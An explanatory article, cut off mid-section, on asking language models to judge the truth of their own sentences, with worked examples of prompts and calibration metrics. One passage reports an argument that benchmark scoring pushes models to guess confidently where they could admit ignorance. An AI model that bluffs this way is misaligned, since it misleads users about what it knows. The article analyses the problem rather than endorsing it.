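# Asking a language model whether its own sentences are true: prompt designs, what they measure and how they fail

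## Why ask a model about its own sentences

Self-judgement means asking a large language model whether text it wrote is true. The model answers "true" or "false", or gives a number on a scale. It uses no search engine or reference work, so the method needs few resources. The method is also a little odd, because the model that wrote a false sentence has to recognise that it is false.

A single example shows most of the difficulties: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903." The sentence makes three claims. Her birthplace and birth year are correct, but her 1903 prize was in physics, and she won the chemistry prize in 1911. A reader can easily miss the error because the other two details are right.

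### How a fluent sentence comes to be false

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of being next. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. No step in this loop looks up a fact. After "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in", both "Physics" and "Chemistry" are natural continuations, since she won both prizes. If the software picks "Chemistry" and "in 1903" follows, the sentence reads smoothly but is false, because her 1903 prize was in Physics.

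The probabilities come from pre-training, in which a model learns to match the patterns of a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that this objective leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Their argument runs through a sorting task. Take a mixture of strings, half of them valid text and half random errors, and sort it with the model's own probabilities: count a string as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous strings. Then

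generated error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid strings, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that Kalai and colleagues expect to be small after pre-training. When facts follow no pattern, a model can't reliably sort true statements from false ones, and it also makes errors when writing about such facts. Birthdays are the standard example, since each has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

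This result implies that writing valid text is in a sense harder than telling it from invalid text, so a model might recognise an error that it failed to avoid. But the proof classifies a string by the probability the model assigns to it, not by asking the model a question, so it does not show that a prompt would work. No prompt can recover a birthday that the training text barely contained. A prompt is more likely to help with the dates of Curie's two prizes, because many texts record them and a model that mixed them up may still be able to spot the error.

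After pre-training, a model only continues text. Post-training, a further round of training on instructions, preferences or rewards, turns it into an assistant. This reduces some kinds of falsehood, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it also preserves a habit of guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who optimise for such tests will tend to get models that guess. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how much guessing they cause.

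Post-training also introduces the chat format. As O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* explains, chat software puts a person's text into user messages and the model's replies into assistant messages, or turns. The model still continues a single string of tokens. In a typical self-judgement, a sentence the model wrote in an assistant turn is quoted in a user turn with a question about it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that the models in its experiments had no way to tell tokens they had written from tokens supplied by a third party. "Self-judgement" therefore means that the same model writes and judges the sentence, which does not imply that it recognises the sentence as its own.

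### Two prompts for one sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, put both kinds of question to models about sentences from long answers. A true-or-false prompt in the same spirit, for the Curie sentence, could read:

> Is the following sentence factually correct? Reply with one word, True or False.
>
> Sentence: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903.

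One can take the reply at its word. One can also look behind it, at the probability that the model gave to the token "True" before the software picked a reply. That probability is known as P(True), and it comes from Kadavath and colleagues. A rating prompt asks for the number outright:

> How sure are you that the following sentence is factually correct? Reply with a whole number from 0 (surely false) to 10 (surely true).
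>
> Sentence: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903.

The model replies to this prompt with a verbalised confidence, which is a confidence written out as a number or a phrase. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to state such confidences, and in 2023 Tian and colleagues obtained them from chat assistants by prompting.

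The Curie sentence as a whole is false because one of its three claims is false, so a well-informed model should answer "False" to the true-or-false prompt and something near 0 to the rating prompt. The rating is supposed to express how certain the model is that the whole sentence is true, but a model might instead rate how much of the sentence is right and answer 6 or 7, since two of the three claims are true. One remedy is to split the sentence into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and ask about each claim separately.

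### Three sources of a confidence score

Prompting is one of three common ways to get a confidence score for a sentence. The others are token probability and sampling agreement.

**Token probability** uses the numbers that the model computes anyway. For a prompt x and a text s made of tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, the probability of the whole text is a product:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

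The product of the token probabilities shrinks as a sentence gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12, however true the sentence is, so researchers usually average the log probabilities instead. Averaging doesn't fix a more serious problem. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the number reflects a claim's wording as well as its content. "Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw was Curie's birthplace" state the same fact but will generally get different probabilities.

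**Sampling agreement** ignores the wording and measures how often the model repeats a claim. Suppose a model is asked ten times for a short life of Marie Curie. If all ten texts say she was born in Warsaw and only three say her 1903 prize was for chemistry, the claims score 1.0 and 0.3. The idea is that a model will repeat facts it has learned well, while its guesses will vary. But a model can also repeat the same error every time, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

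**Self-judgement** means asking the model whether its own sentences are true. The question can address one claim at a time and be worded freely, and the method doesn't require comparing texts. Researchers have developed fewer variants of it than of the alternatives. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), for example, compares 27 confidence methods for medical consultations, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use consistency between answers and four ask the model.

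The three methods need different amounts of computation. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports token counts for Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four classification tasks where each answer was a single label. Compared with giving the answer alone, token probability used 1.0 times as many tokens, a stated confidence 1.7 times and agreement among four samples 4.0 times. The gap can widen with long texts, because every sample is a whole new passage and another program has to compare the passages. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a rating after each sentence, and it got through 792 prompts about twenty times faster than a leading sampling method. Ordinary self-judgement has a smaller speed advantage, because it has to send each finished sentence back to the model in a separate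 request.

A one-word verdict from a reasoning model may not be cheap, because the model generates hidden reasoning before its visible reply. OpenAI bills that reasoning as output, and it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens depending on the problem.

Access to a model's probabilities matters as much as price. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read all of its probabilities, but users of commercial models often cannot. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic has never provided them. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* confirmed that the Gemini 3 generation no longer returns them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with reasoning switched off. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

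This affects self-judgement too, because P(True) is a token probability. If a model returns only text, a user can still read the word "True" or "False", ask for a rating, or ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies. The last option again requires the extra compute of sampling.

### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

The literature uses "uncertainty" and "confidence" loosely. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) treats uncertainty and a lack of confidence as mostly the same thing, and reports that much of the field does too. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) distinguish between them in *Generating with Confidence*, and the distinction is useful for judging sentences.

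Uncertainty, in their sense, belongs to a question. It measures how widely the possible answers spread, and a usual measure is the entropy of the answers:

U(x) = −Σ p(s | x) log p(s | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers s. Confidence belongs to a question together with one particular answer, and the simplest measure of it is the probability p(s | x) of that answer. Suppose a model, asked for the field of Curie's 1903 prize, gives "physics" a probability of 0.7 and "chemistry" 0.3. The entropy is about 0.61 whichever answer comes out. Confidence is 0.7 in one answer and 0.3 in the other. Only confidence can tell a reader which of two conflicting sentences to distrust. In their experiments on question-answering datasets, Lin, Trivedi and Sun found it the more reliable guide to whether a given answer was correct.

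Kadavath and colleagues made a similar distinction between P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is true, and P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. Asking a model to judge a sentence it has already written is closer to P(True). Sampling agreement can be used for either purpose. Mahaut and colleagues apply it only to questions, because the model needs something to answer repeatedly. The Curie calculation above instead uses it to measure confidence in one fixed claim, by counting how many samples support that claim.

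### Evidence and other judges

A prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 10 can also be used to judge another model's sentences. Zhang and colleagues used one to produce the truth labels against which they scored the models' ratings of their own sentences. They gave GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, each sentence along with Wikipedia pages or the top ten Google results for its subject, and asked how accurate the sentence was. A worked example in that prompt is a sentence about Curie that correctly gives her prizes as physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, and it is rated 10.

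Unlike self-judgement, this procedure supplies evidence, so the verdict can rest on a document that someone else can inspect. It also uses a second model. Even without documents, a second model may have learned facts that the writer of the sentence missed, and different models often err differently. Self-judgement adds no information about the world to what the model already had, so it can at most bring out knowledge that the model failed to use while writing. That may be enough for the Curie sentence, but for an obscure birthday that the model never learned, the best outcome is a low rating.

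### What people do with the scores

The simplest use is to flag doubtful sentences for a reader. Zhang and colleagues trained a model whose sample answer about a rare neurological disease includes a false sentence about treating a bacterial infection with antibiotics. That sentence is rated 2, while most of the sentences around it are rated 7 or higher. Another sample answer, about the American court case that set the standard for scientific testimony, falsely states that the ruling handed the evaluation of experts to a panel of scientific advisors. That statement is rated 8, so a reader who checked only the low-rated sentences would miss the error.

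A system may also withhold an answer that scores below some threshold, or pass it to a person. An editor who has time to check only ten of two hundred claims can start with the lowest-rated. Similar schemes are spreading to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps and could stop or ask for help when a score is low. The evidence for agents is discouraging so far. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

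Researchers often use self-judgement as a baseline that a new detection method has to beat. It takes a few lines of prompt and no training, so Zhang and colleagues included both P(True) and a prompted rating among the baselines for their own system.

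## Calibration and separation: how self-judgements are scored

To score a set of self-judgements, a researcher needs two numbers for each sentence: the model's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a truth label, which records the verdict of a check against evidence. Good ratings have the right level, so that about 80% of the sentences rated 0.8 are true. This property is called calibration. Good ratings also put true sentences above false ones, which is separation. Ratings c are perfectly calibrated if

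P(true | c = q) = q for every rating q that the model gives

and they separate perfectly if every true sentence has a higher rating than every false one. A model can have either property without the other.

### Ten sentences, two models

Suppose a text has ten sentences, eight of them true. Model A rates every sentence 0.8. Model B rates the eight true sentences 1.0 and the two false ones 0.6. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes the three scores in common use.

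**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the ratings into bins, usually ten of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average rating and the share of true sentences, and then it averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |share true in bin k − average rating in bin k|

where nₖ is the number of sentences in bin k and N the number overall. Model A fills one bin, in which the average rating and the share of true sentences are both 0.8, so its ECE is 0. Model B has no gap at 1.0 but a gap of 0.6 for the two false sentences, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

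**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between the rating cᵢ and the label yᵢ, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Model A scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and Model B scores (2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.072, where lower is better.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only separation. Each true sentence is paired with each false one, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the true sentence has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Model A gives both sentences the same rating in every pair, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B rates the true sentence higher in every pair, so it gets 1.

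| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.12 | 0.072 | 1 |

Only Model B is useful for flagging errors, despite its worse ECE. A reader who checks every sentence it rates below 1.0 will find both false sentences without checking any true ones. With Model A's ratings, the reader can expect about two errors but can't tell where they are, though the estimate might help in deciding whether to use the text at all.

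Model B's fault is also easier to repair. With some labelled sentences, a developer can learn that a rating of 0.6 from this model means "false" and rescale the ratings. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) point out in *LITCAB* that such rescaling never changes the order of the outputs, so it cannot help Model A. Without labelled sentences, a user of Model B would not know where to put the threshold, and a natural first guess of 0.5 would flag no sentences as false.

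The Brier score responds to both calibration and separation. If a sentence has a probability q of being true and the model rates it c, the expected penalty is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is smallest when c equals q. Statisticians call a score with this feature a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each, in which half of the answers were correct on average. A rater that always gave 0.5 got an ECE of 0.00, the same as an oracle with access to every label. Its Brier score was 0.25 against the oracle's 0, and its AUROC was 0.50 against 1.

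### When most sentences are true

Consider a model that answers "9 out of 10" whatever the sentence. Its scores depend only on how many of the sentences happen to be true:

| Share of true sentences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

On texts about famous people, where nearly everything a strong model writes is right, this model gets an excellent ECE and a respectable Brier score. On texts about obscure people its scores are terrible, although its behaviour has not changed. A low ECE therefore means little unless we also know the share of true sentences and what a constant rating would have scored on the same texts. The constant to use is the share of true sentences, which always gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of share × (1 − share). For the ten sentences above, that Brier score is 0.16, the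 same as Model A's.

### Crowded ratings

Real models come close to this caricature. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for confidence ratings from 0 to 100 on short questions and maths problems, and each model's three most common ratings made up at least 78% of its total. This crowding, called saturation, is a problem for ECE because it leaves most of the bins empty or nearly empty. If a model hardly ever gives a rating below 0.8, its ECE contains almost no evidence about how often it would be right at a rating of 0.3.

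The ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Two errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin, but count in full if they fall in different bins. Dai and Wang computed an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 on a multiple-choice exam using ten bins of equal width, and 0.051 from the same ratings using ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Binning alone could therefore explain a difference of that size between methods in different papers.

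Saturation also limits what a threshold can do. Suppose that 80 of 100 sentences are true and the model uses only two ratings:

| Rating | True sentences | False sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 |

The ECE is 0.06, which looks good. Flagging every sentence rated below 0.9 catches 8 of the 20 false sentences but also flags 10 true ones. The remaining sentences, true and false, are all rated 0.9, so catching any of the other 12 false ones means flagging the whole text.

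Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the same thing when they used P(True) on short trivia answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model. Many of the values were at the very top of the scale, so even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers accepted 24% of the false ones. The AUROC was still good, at 0.82, because it averages over all possible thresholds and gives half credit when a true and a false answer tie, though no threshold can separate them. Someone with a fixed amount of time for checking may learn more from accuracy at coverage, which Liu and colleagues report. This is the share of statements that are true among, for example, the highest-rated 80%.

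Wang and Stengel-Eskin also measure saturation directly, as the share of pairs of statements whose ratings differ. The share was 0.67 for P(True) on the trivia answers. They acknowledge that more varied ratings are not necessarily better. Model B separates true statements from false ones perfectly, although its ratings differ in only 16 of 45 pairs (0.36), while random numbers would score close to 1.

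### One text or many

AUROC can also mislead when the sentences come from several texts. For example, a model might write two biographies of ten sentences each. In one, about a famous chemist, nine sentences are true and the model rates all ten 0.9. In the other, about a minor local politician, four are true and the model rates all ten 0.4. Over all twenty sentences, the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.77, which suggests that the model is decent at detecting errors. But the AUROC is above 0.5 only because the model gave lower ratings to the biography with more errors. Within each biography every rating is the same, so the ratings don't help a reader find the false sentences.

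*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) distinguishes macro-AUROC, which pools the units of all texts, from micro-AUROC, which compares only units of the same text. The two can differ widely. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, one rater used only the difficulty of each question, so it gave all ten answers to a question the same rating. Over the pooled answers it reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but within any one question its AUROC would be 0.5. Micro-AUROC is the relevant figure for flagging sentences in a single long text, but a paper that reports one AUROC for a whole dataset has usually pooled the units of all its texts.

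### Partly true sentences

All of this assumes that a sentence is either true or false. Some researchers prefer to give a partly true sentence, like the one about Marie Curie's prize, a grade such as 0.6. The Brier score works unchanged with these grades, since yᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1, but AUROC doesn't because it requires one group of true sentences and one of false ones.

Spearman correlation, which replaces it, is the correlation between the sentences' ranks by rating and their ranks by label. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is undefined for a model like A, whose ratings never vary.

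For calibration there is ECE-M, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, devised for whole answers that can be partly correct. A single rating for such an answer could mean either the chance that all of it is right or the share that is right, so they collect a confidence for each grade s, for instance by having the model mark the same answer from 0 to 5 many times and counting how often each mark comes up. They compute an ordinary ECE for each grade and weight it by how common the grade is:

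ECE-M = Σₛ P(label = s) × ECE(s)

ECE-M treats the grades as unrelated categories, so confusing a 4 with a 5 counts as much as confusing a 0 with a 5. Huang and colleagues therefore also report a correlation.

Zhang and colleagues, whose models give one rating per sentence, report the Brier score, ECE-M and Spearman correlation together. Their baseline, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no extra training, shows why one measure is not enough. When it rated the sentences of long answers on one dataset, its ECE-M was 0.06, far better than the 0.215 of a leading sampling method, but its Spearman correlation was 0.09, against 0.57 for the sampling method. Calibration error alone would have ranked the baseline higher, although its ratings contained almost no information. On a set of biographies, the baseline's ECE-M rose to 0.24 and its correlation fell to 0.01. This is how a rating that barely depends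 on the sentence would behave as the share of true content changes.

### Meta-d′

Studies of rating scales often borrow a measure from psychology called meta-d′ ("meta d-prime"). It is based on signal detection theory, which models the ratings of correct and incorrect answers as two bell curves of equal width. The further apart the curves are, the better the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is calculated from H, the share of correct answers rated above some threshold, and F, the share of incorrect answers rated above it.

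distance = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones lie above the threshold, the distance is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37. If the two shares are equal, the distance is 0.

Psychologists devised the measure for experiments in which a person first makes a choice, such as whether a faint light appeared, and then says how sure they are. The choices yield d′, which measures how well the person can tell light from no light. The confidence ratings yield meta-d′, which measures in the same units how well the person can tell their right choices from their wrong ones. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is meant to correct for task difficulty. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information that went into the choices, while 0.7 means they use only part of it.

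Dai and Wang use both numbers for language models and recommend meta-d′ alongside ECE because it needs no bins. The ratio is harder to interpret in their study than in psychology. They calculate d′ with the same formula as meta-d′ and from the same confidence ratings, changing only the threshold. Taken as written, their ratio therefore compares two cut-offs on one set of ratings, rather than what a model knows with how well it monitors that knowledge. Meta-d′ alone is still a reasonable measure of separation at their chosen thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, though, like any measure with a fixed threshold, it has problems when ratings crowd together. Perfect separation would make it infinite, so they add 0.5 to each count before calculating the shares.

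### How researchers make the truth labels

Every score described so far requires truth labels. For a short answer, researchers can compare the model's reply with a reference answer. A long text has no reference answer, so they usually label its claims with a procedure from FActScore, a method for checking biographies that Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. In Liu and colleagues' version, GPT-3.5 splits the text into atomic claims, a search program fetches relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-4 decides whether the passages support it. Supported claims count as true and all others as false.

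WildHallucinations, a 2024 dataset, is broader. Its 7,919 subjects come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and it includes the Google results that Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4o as evidence. They instruct GPT-4o to grade each sentence whole, but first to go through its names, dates, places and other details one by one and write an analysis. A 10 means the sentence has no errors, 7 to 9 means it has minor issues, 4 to 6 means it mixes right and wrong, and 0 means it is entirely wrong. The Curie sentence probably belongs in the 4 to 6 band, but a lenient checker could call a wrong prize a minor issue and give it a 7.

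To test whether people would agree with such verdicts, Zhang and colleagues drew 50 texts (312 sentences) from WildHallucinations and had two annotators with master's degrees in computer science grade the sentences using the same instructions as GPT-4o. The Spearman correlation was 0.91 between the two annotators and 0.88 between GPT-4o and their average, so GPT-4o ranked the sentences nearly as a second person would. But a rank correlation would not reveal a checker that is consistently one grade too generous, and that bias would distort ECE-M and the Brier score. The test also doesn't show whether the instructions and search results were good.

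Agreement is higher still for short answers. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's distractor paper, one of the two compared their own verdicts with those of the judging models and agreed on 96 of 100 answers in one dataset and 99 of 100 in another. Most of the disagreements were debatable, such as whether "a gun" is correct when the reference answer is "a machine gun". The paper reports no such comparison for its biography claims, where GPT-4.1 did both the splitting and the checking.

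### What wrong labels do to the scores

If the checker mislabels one true sentence as false in the ten-sentence example, Model A's AUROC stays at 0.5 because its scores don't separate true sentences from false ones. The better model, Model B, sees its AUROC fall from 1 to 0.83 and its ECE nearly double, from 0.12 to 0.22.

If the errors strike at random, one can calculate the damage. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives that when each label is wrong with probability p,

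measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the labels are wrong and true and false statements are equally common, a true AUROC of 0.9 is measured as 0.82. The loss is greater for long texts from good models, because most of their sentences are true. If 80% of the sentences are true and 10% of the labels are wrong, then out of every 100 sentences, 18 false ones and 8 true ones are labelled "false", and the measured AUROC drops to about 0.77. Random labelling errors shrink every method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best method should still rank first.

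Label errors that correlate with the model's ratings are more harmful than random ones. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two and traces some of the correlated errors to answer length. If a checker tends to approve long sentences and the model tends to rate them highly, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to truth, which raises the measured AUROC. Shared misconceptions could have the same effect. If the checking model and the writing model learned the same falsehood, and the retrieved passages don't contradict it, a sentence that states it will be rated highly and labelled true.

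Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, measured how the quality of correctness labels affects the scoring of confidence methods on short answers. They labelled the answers of four small models by hand, then scored seven confidence methods against those labels and against automatic judges of varying quality. With the human labels, P(True) was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.79. Judges that agreed well with the human labels lowered this by 0.06 on average. Poor judges lowered it by 0.37, to below the chance level of 0.5, and ranked P(True) between sixth and seventh. Random labelling errors cannot push a good method below chance except by bad luck in a small sample, which may have played some part here because each setting had only about 100 answers. Poor judges also often made the weakest methods look better than they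 were. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automatic judges, only 14 compared the judges with people.

Sentences that nobody can verify are another problem in long texts. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues follow, a true claim counts as false if the retrieved Wikipedia passages don't mention it. A model that learned the fact elsewhere and rates it 0.9 is then penalised for a correct rating. This will happen most with obscure subjects, where readers most need the ratings. Leaving unsupported claims out of the scoring avoids the penalty, but it also leaves out many fabrications, because sources rarely contradict a fact that a model has just made up. Some sentences, such as "her work inspired generations of scientists", can hardly be labelled true or false.

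Amit and colleagues avoid the difficulty by not using ordinary prose. Their benchmark, SALT, consists of generated tasks with long outputs and exactly one right answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so a program can label every entry correctly by comparing strings, without a judge. But a matrix entry is very different from a sentence about Marie Curie, and a model that can identify its arithmetic errors may still be unable to identify its factual errors.

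## What is judged and when: passage, sentence or claim, during or after writing

Before wording a self-judgement prompt, a researcher has to decide how much text the model should judge at once. The usual units are the passage (a whole answer or paragraph), the sentence, and the atomic claim, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A separate choice is whether the model rates each sentence as soon as it has written it or goes back over the text when it is complete.

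### One rating for several claims

One of the three claims in the Curie sentence is wrong, so a strict rater would call the whole sentence false, while a lenient rater would call it mostly right.

The two views also give different numbers when the model is unsure. Suppose a model gives each of the three claims a 0.9 chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.9³, or about 0.73, while the expected share of true claims is 0.9. For a passage of twenty independent claims at 0.95 each, the chance that the whole passage is true is about 0.36, while the expected share of true claims is 0.95.

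On the strict view, a rating should never exceed the model's confidence in the weakest claim:

P(all claims true) ≤ the smallest P(claim true)

On the lenient view, the rating for a whole answer should equal the average confidence in its claims. Neither view justifies a rating near the confidence in the strongest claim, yet models seem to give one. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, had five models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answer questions at length and rate the accuracy of their answers from 0 to 1. One prompt asked about the whole answer, and another quoted a single fact from it. The whole-answer ratings were distributed much like the highest fact rating in each answer. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed answers, the stated confidence averaged 0.87 for whole answers and 0.81 for single facts. These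 models are old, and comparing overall distributions doesn't show that each rating matched the highest fact rating in its answer. Still, the result suggests that a single rating for a long answer will hide the doubtful parts.

A graded truth label, such as 5 out of 10 for the Curie sentence, works only if the prompt asks how much of the sentence is correct. Zhang and colleagues use graded labels but ask the model how certain it is that the sentence is factually correct. A model that has learned that the 1903 prize was for physics should answer 0 to that question. If the label is 5, that answer gets a Brier penalty of (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, while a model that answers 5 because it has no relevant information gets no penalty. True-or-false labels suit a prompt that asks whether the whole sentence is correct.

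### Splitting sentences into claims

Splitting the sentence into claims avoids having to choose between the two views. A language model rewrites it as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", "Marie Curie was born in 1867" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903". Each claim is either true or false, and a well-informed model can rate them 10, 10 and 0.

Deciding how finely to split is harder. In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) use one prompt to request the "smallest possible standalone self-contained facts". A model that followed this literally could divide the last claim again, into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". Both are true, because the error was in the combination of field and year. The finer split removes that error, so the sentence goes from two true claims out of three to four out of four.

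If a sentence is split too little, each piece can still mix true and false claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which contains a nationality, a profession and a date. Even the date can be divided, since a model may get the year right and the day wrong. Because there is no natural point at which to stop splitting, two studies can split the same text differently and report different error rates for it.

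The splitter can also introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues print a short biography of Danny Faure, a former president of Seychelles, written by the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The splitter extracted thirteen claims from its six sentences. The biography correctly says that Faure had been Minister of Finance, but one of the extracted claims says Minister of Environment and is labelled "false". If the model gives this claim a low rating, the scoring credits it with detecting an error that the biography never contained. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that someone should compare the extracted claims with the text before trusting the scores.

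Splitting also gives every claim the same weight. In the Faure biography, "Danny Faure is a Seychellois politician" counts as much as an invented post as an African Union envoy. Obvious claims raise the share of true statements, and they can raise the AUROC too, because a model can easily rate them above doubtful ones. Goren and colleagues measure how informative a claim is by how far it narrows down the people, places or things it could describe:

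information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that kind)

The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The measure gives a higher score to claims that are true of fewer people, so "born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" 0. It is used to calculate how much information a text keeps after editing, but it could also be used to weight claims when scoring a model's ratings.

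Despite these problems, some evidence suggests that working with claims is worthwhile. Goren and colleagues had five models split their own long answers into claims, rate them, and replace those with low ratings by vaguer versions, such as a year in place of a full date. They compared this with asking each model to revise its whole answer by removing or softening whatever it was unsure of. When the two procedures kept the same amount of information, the claim-by-claim one left fewer unsupported claims, with an average difference of 11 percentage points on biographies and 4 on LongFact. Part of the gain may come from how the claims were made vaguer. But the strongest of the seven alternatives they tested was a simpler variant that revised low-rated claims without producing a series of vaguer versions, which suggests that the smaller unit itself helps.

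Splitting text into claims takes more computation, because it needs at least one extra request and produces more items to rate. Zhang and colleagues chose to rate sentences partly to avoid this step, and partly because people find a rated sentence easier to interpret than a list of claims. Goren and colleagues report that their whole procedure, including the rewriting, took about as long as setting the model to reason harder.

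### Why averages mislead

Researchers who have ratings for claims or sentences often average them to get one number per passage. Consider a passage with two true and two false claims, and a model that rates the true ones 0 and the false ones 1:

| Claim | Truth label | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The average rating is 0.5 and half of the claims are true, so the passage score is perfect. For the individual claims, the Brier score is 1 and the AUROC is 0, the worst possible values. A reader who relied on these ratings would check both true claims and neither false one.

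Averaging flatters ratings in general. If dᵢ is the difference between a claim's rating and its label, then

(average of dᵢ)² ≤ average of dᵢ²

because positive and negative differences cancel on the left but not on the right. For passages of equal length, the Brier score of the averages can therefore never be worse than the Brier score of the separate ratings.

Averaging can also change which method looks best. Zhang and colleagues report the rank correlation between ratings and labels at both levels. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without extra training, on long answers from WildHallucinations:

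| Method | By sentence | By passage |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each sentence in turn | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Rating a sentence with the whole paragraph shown | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| P(True) | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The first method is the worst at ranking sentences but the best at ranking passages. This reversal is not general, since P(True) led at both levels on the other two datasets. But averaging substantially raised the correlation of every method in the table, so a passage-level figure from one paper is not comparable with a sentence-level figure from another.

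Yuan and colleagues call their expected calibration error "fact-level", but they average the confidences and the labels within each answer before comparing them, so the passage with the reversed ratings would get a perfect score of 0. They also multiply each truth label by the fact's relevance to the question. A true but irrelevant fact can therefore count as 0, which penalises a model that correctly rates it near 1.

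An editor with fifty articles and time to check five can use a passage average as a reasonable guide to which articles are least reliable, but it doesn't show where in an article to look.

### A claim alone or inside its passage

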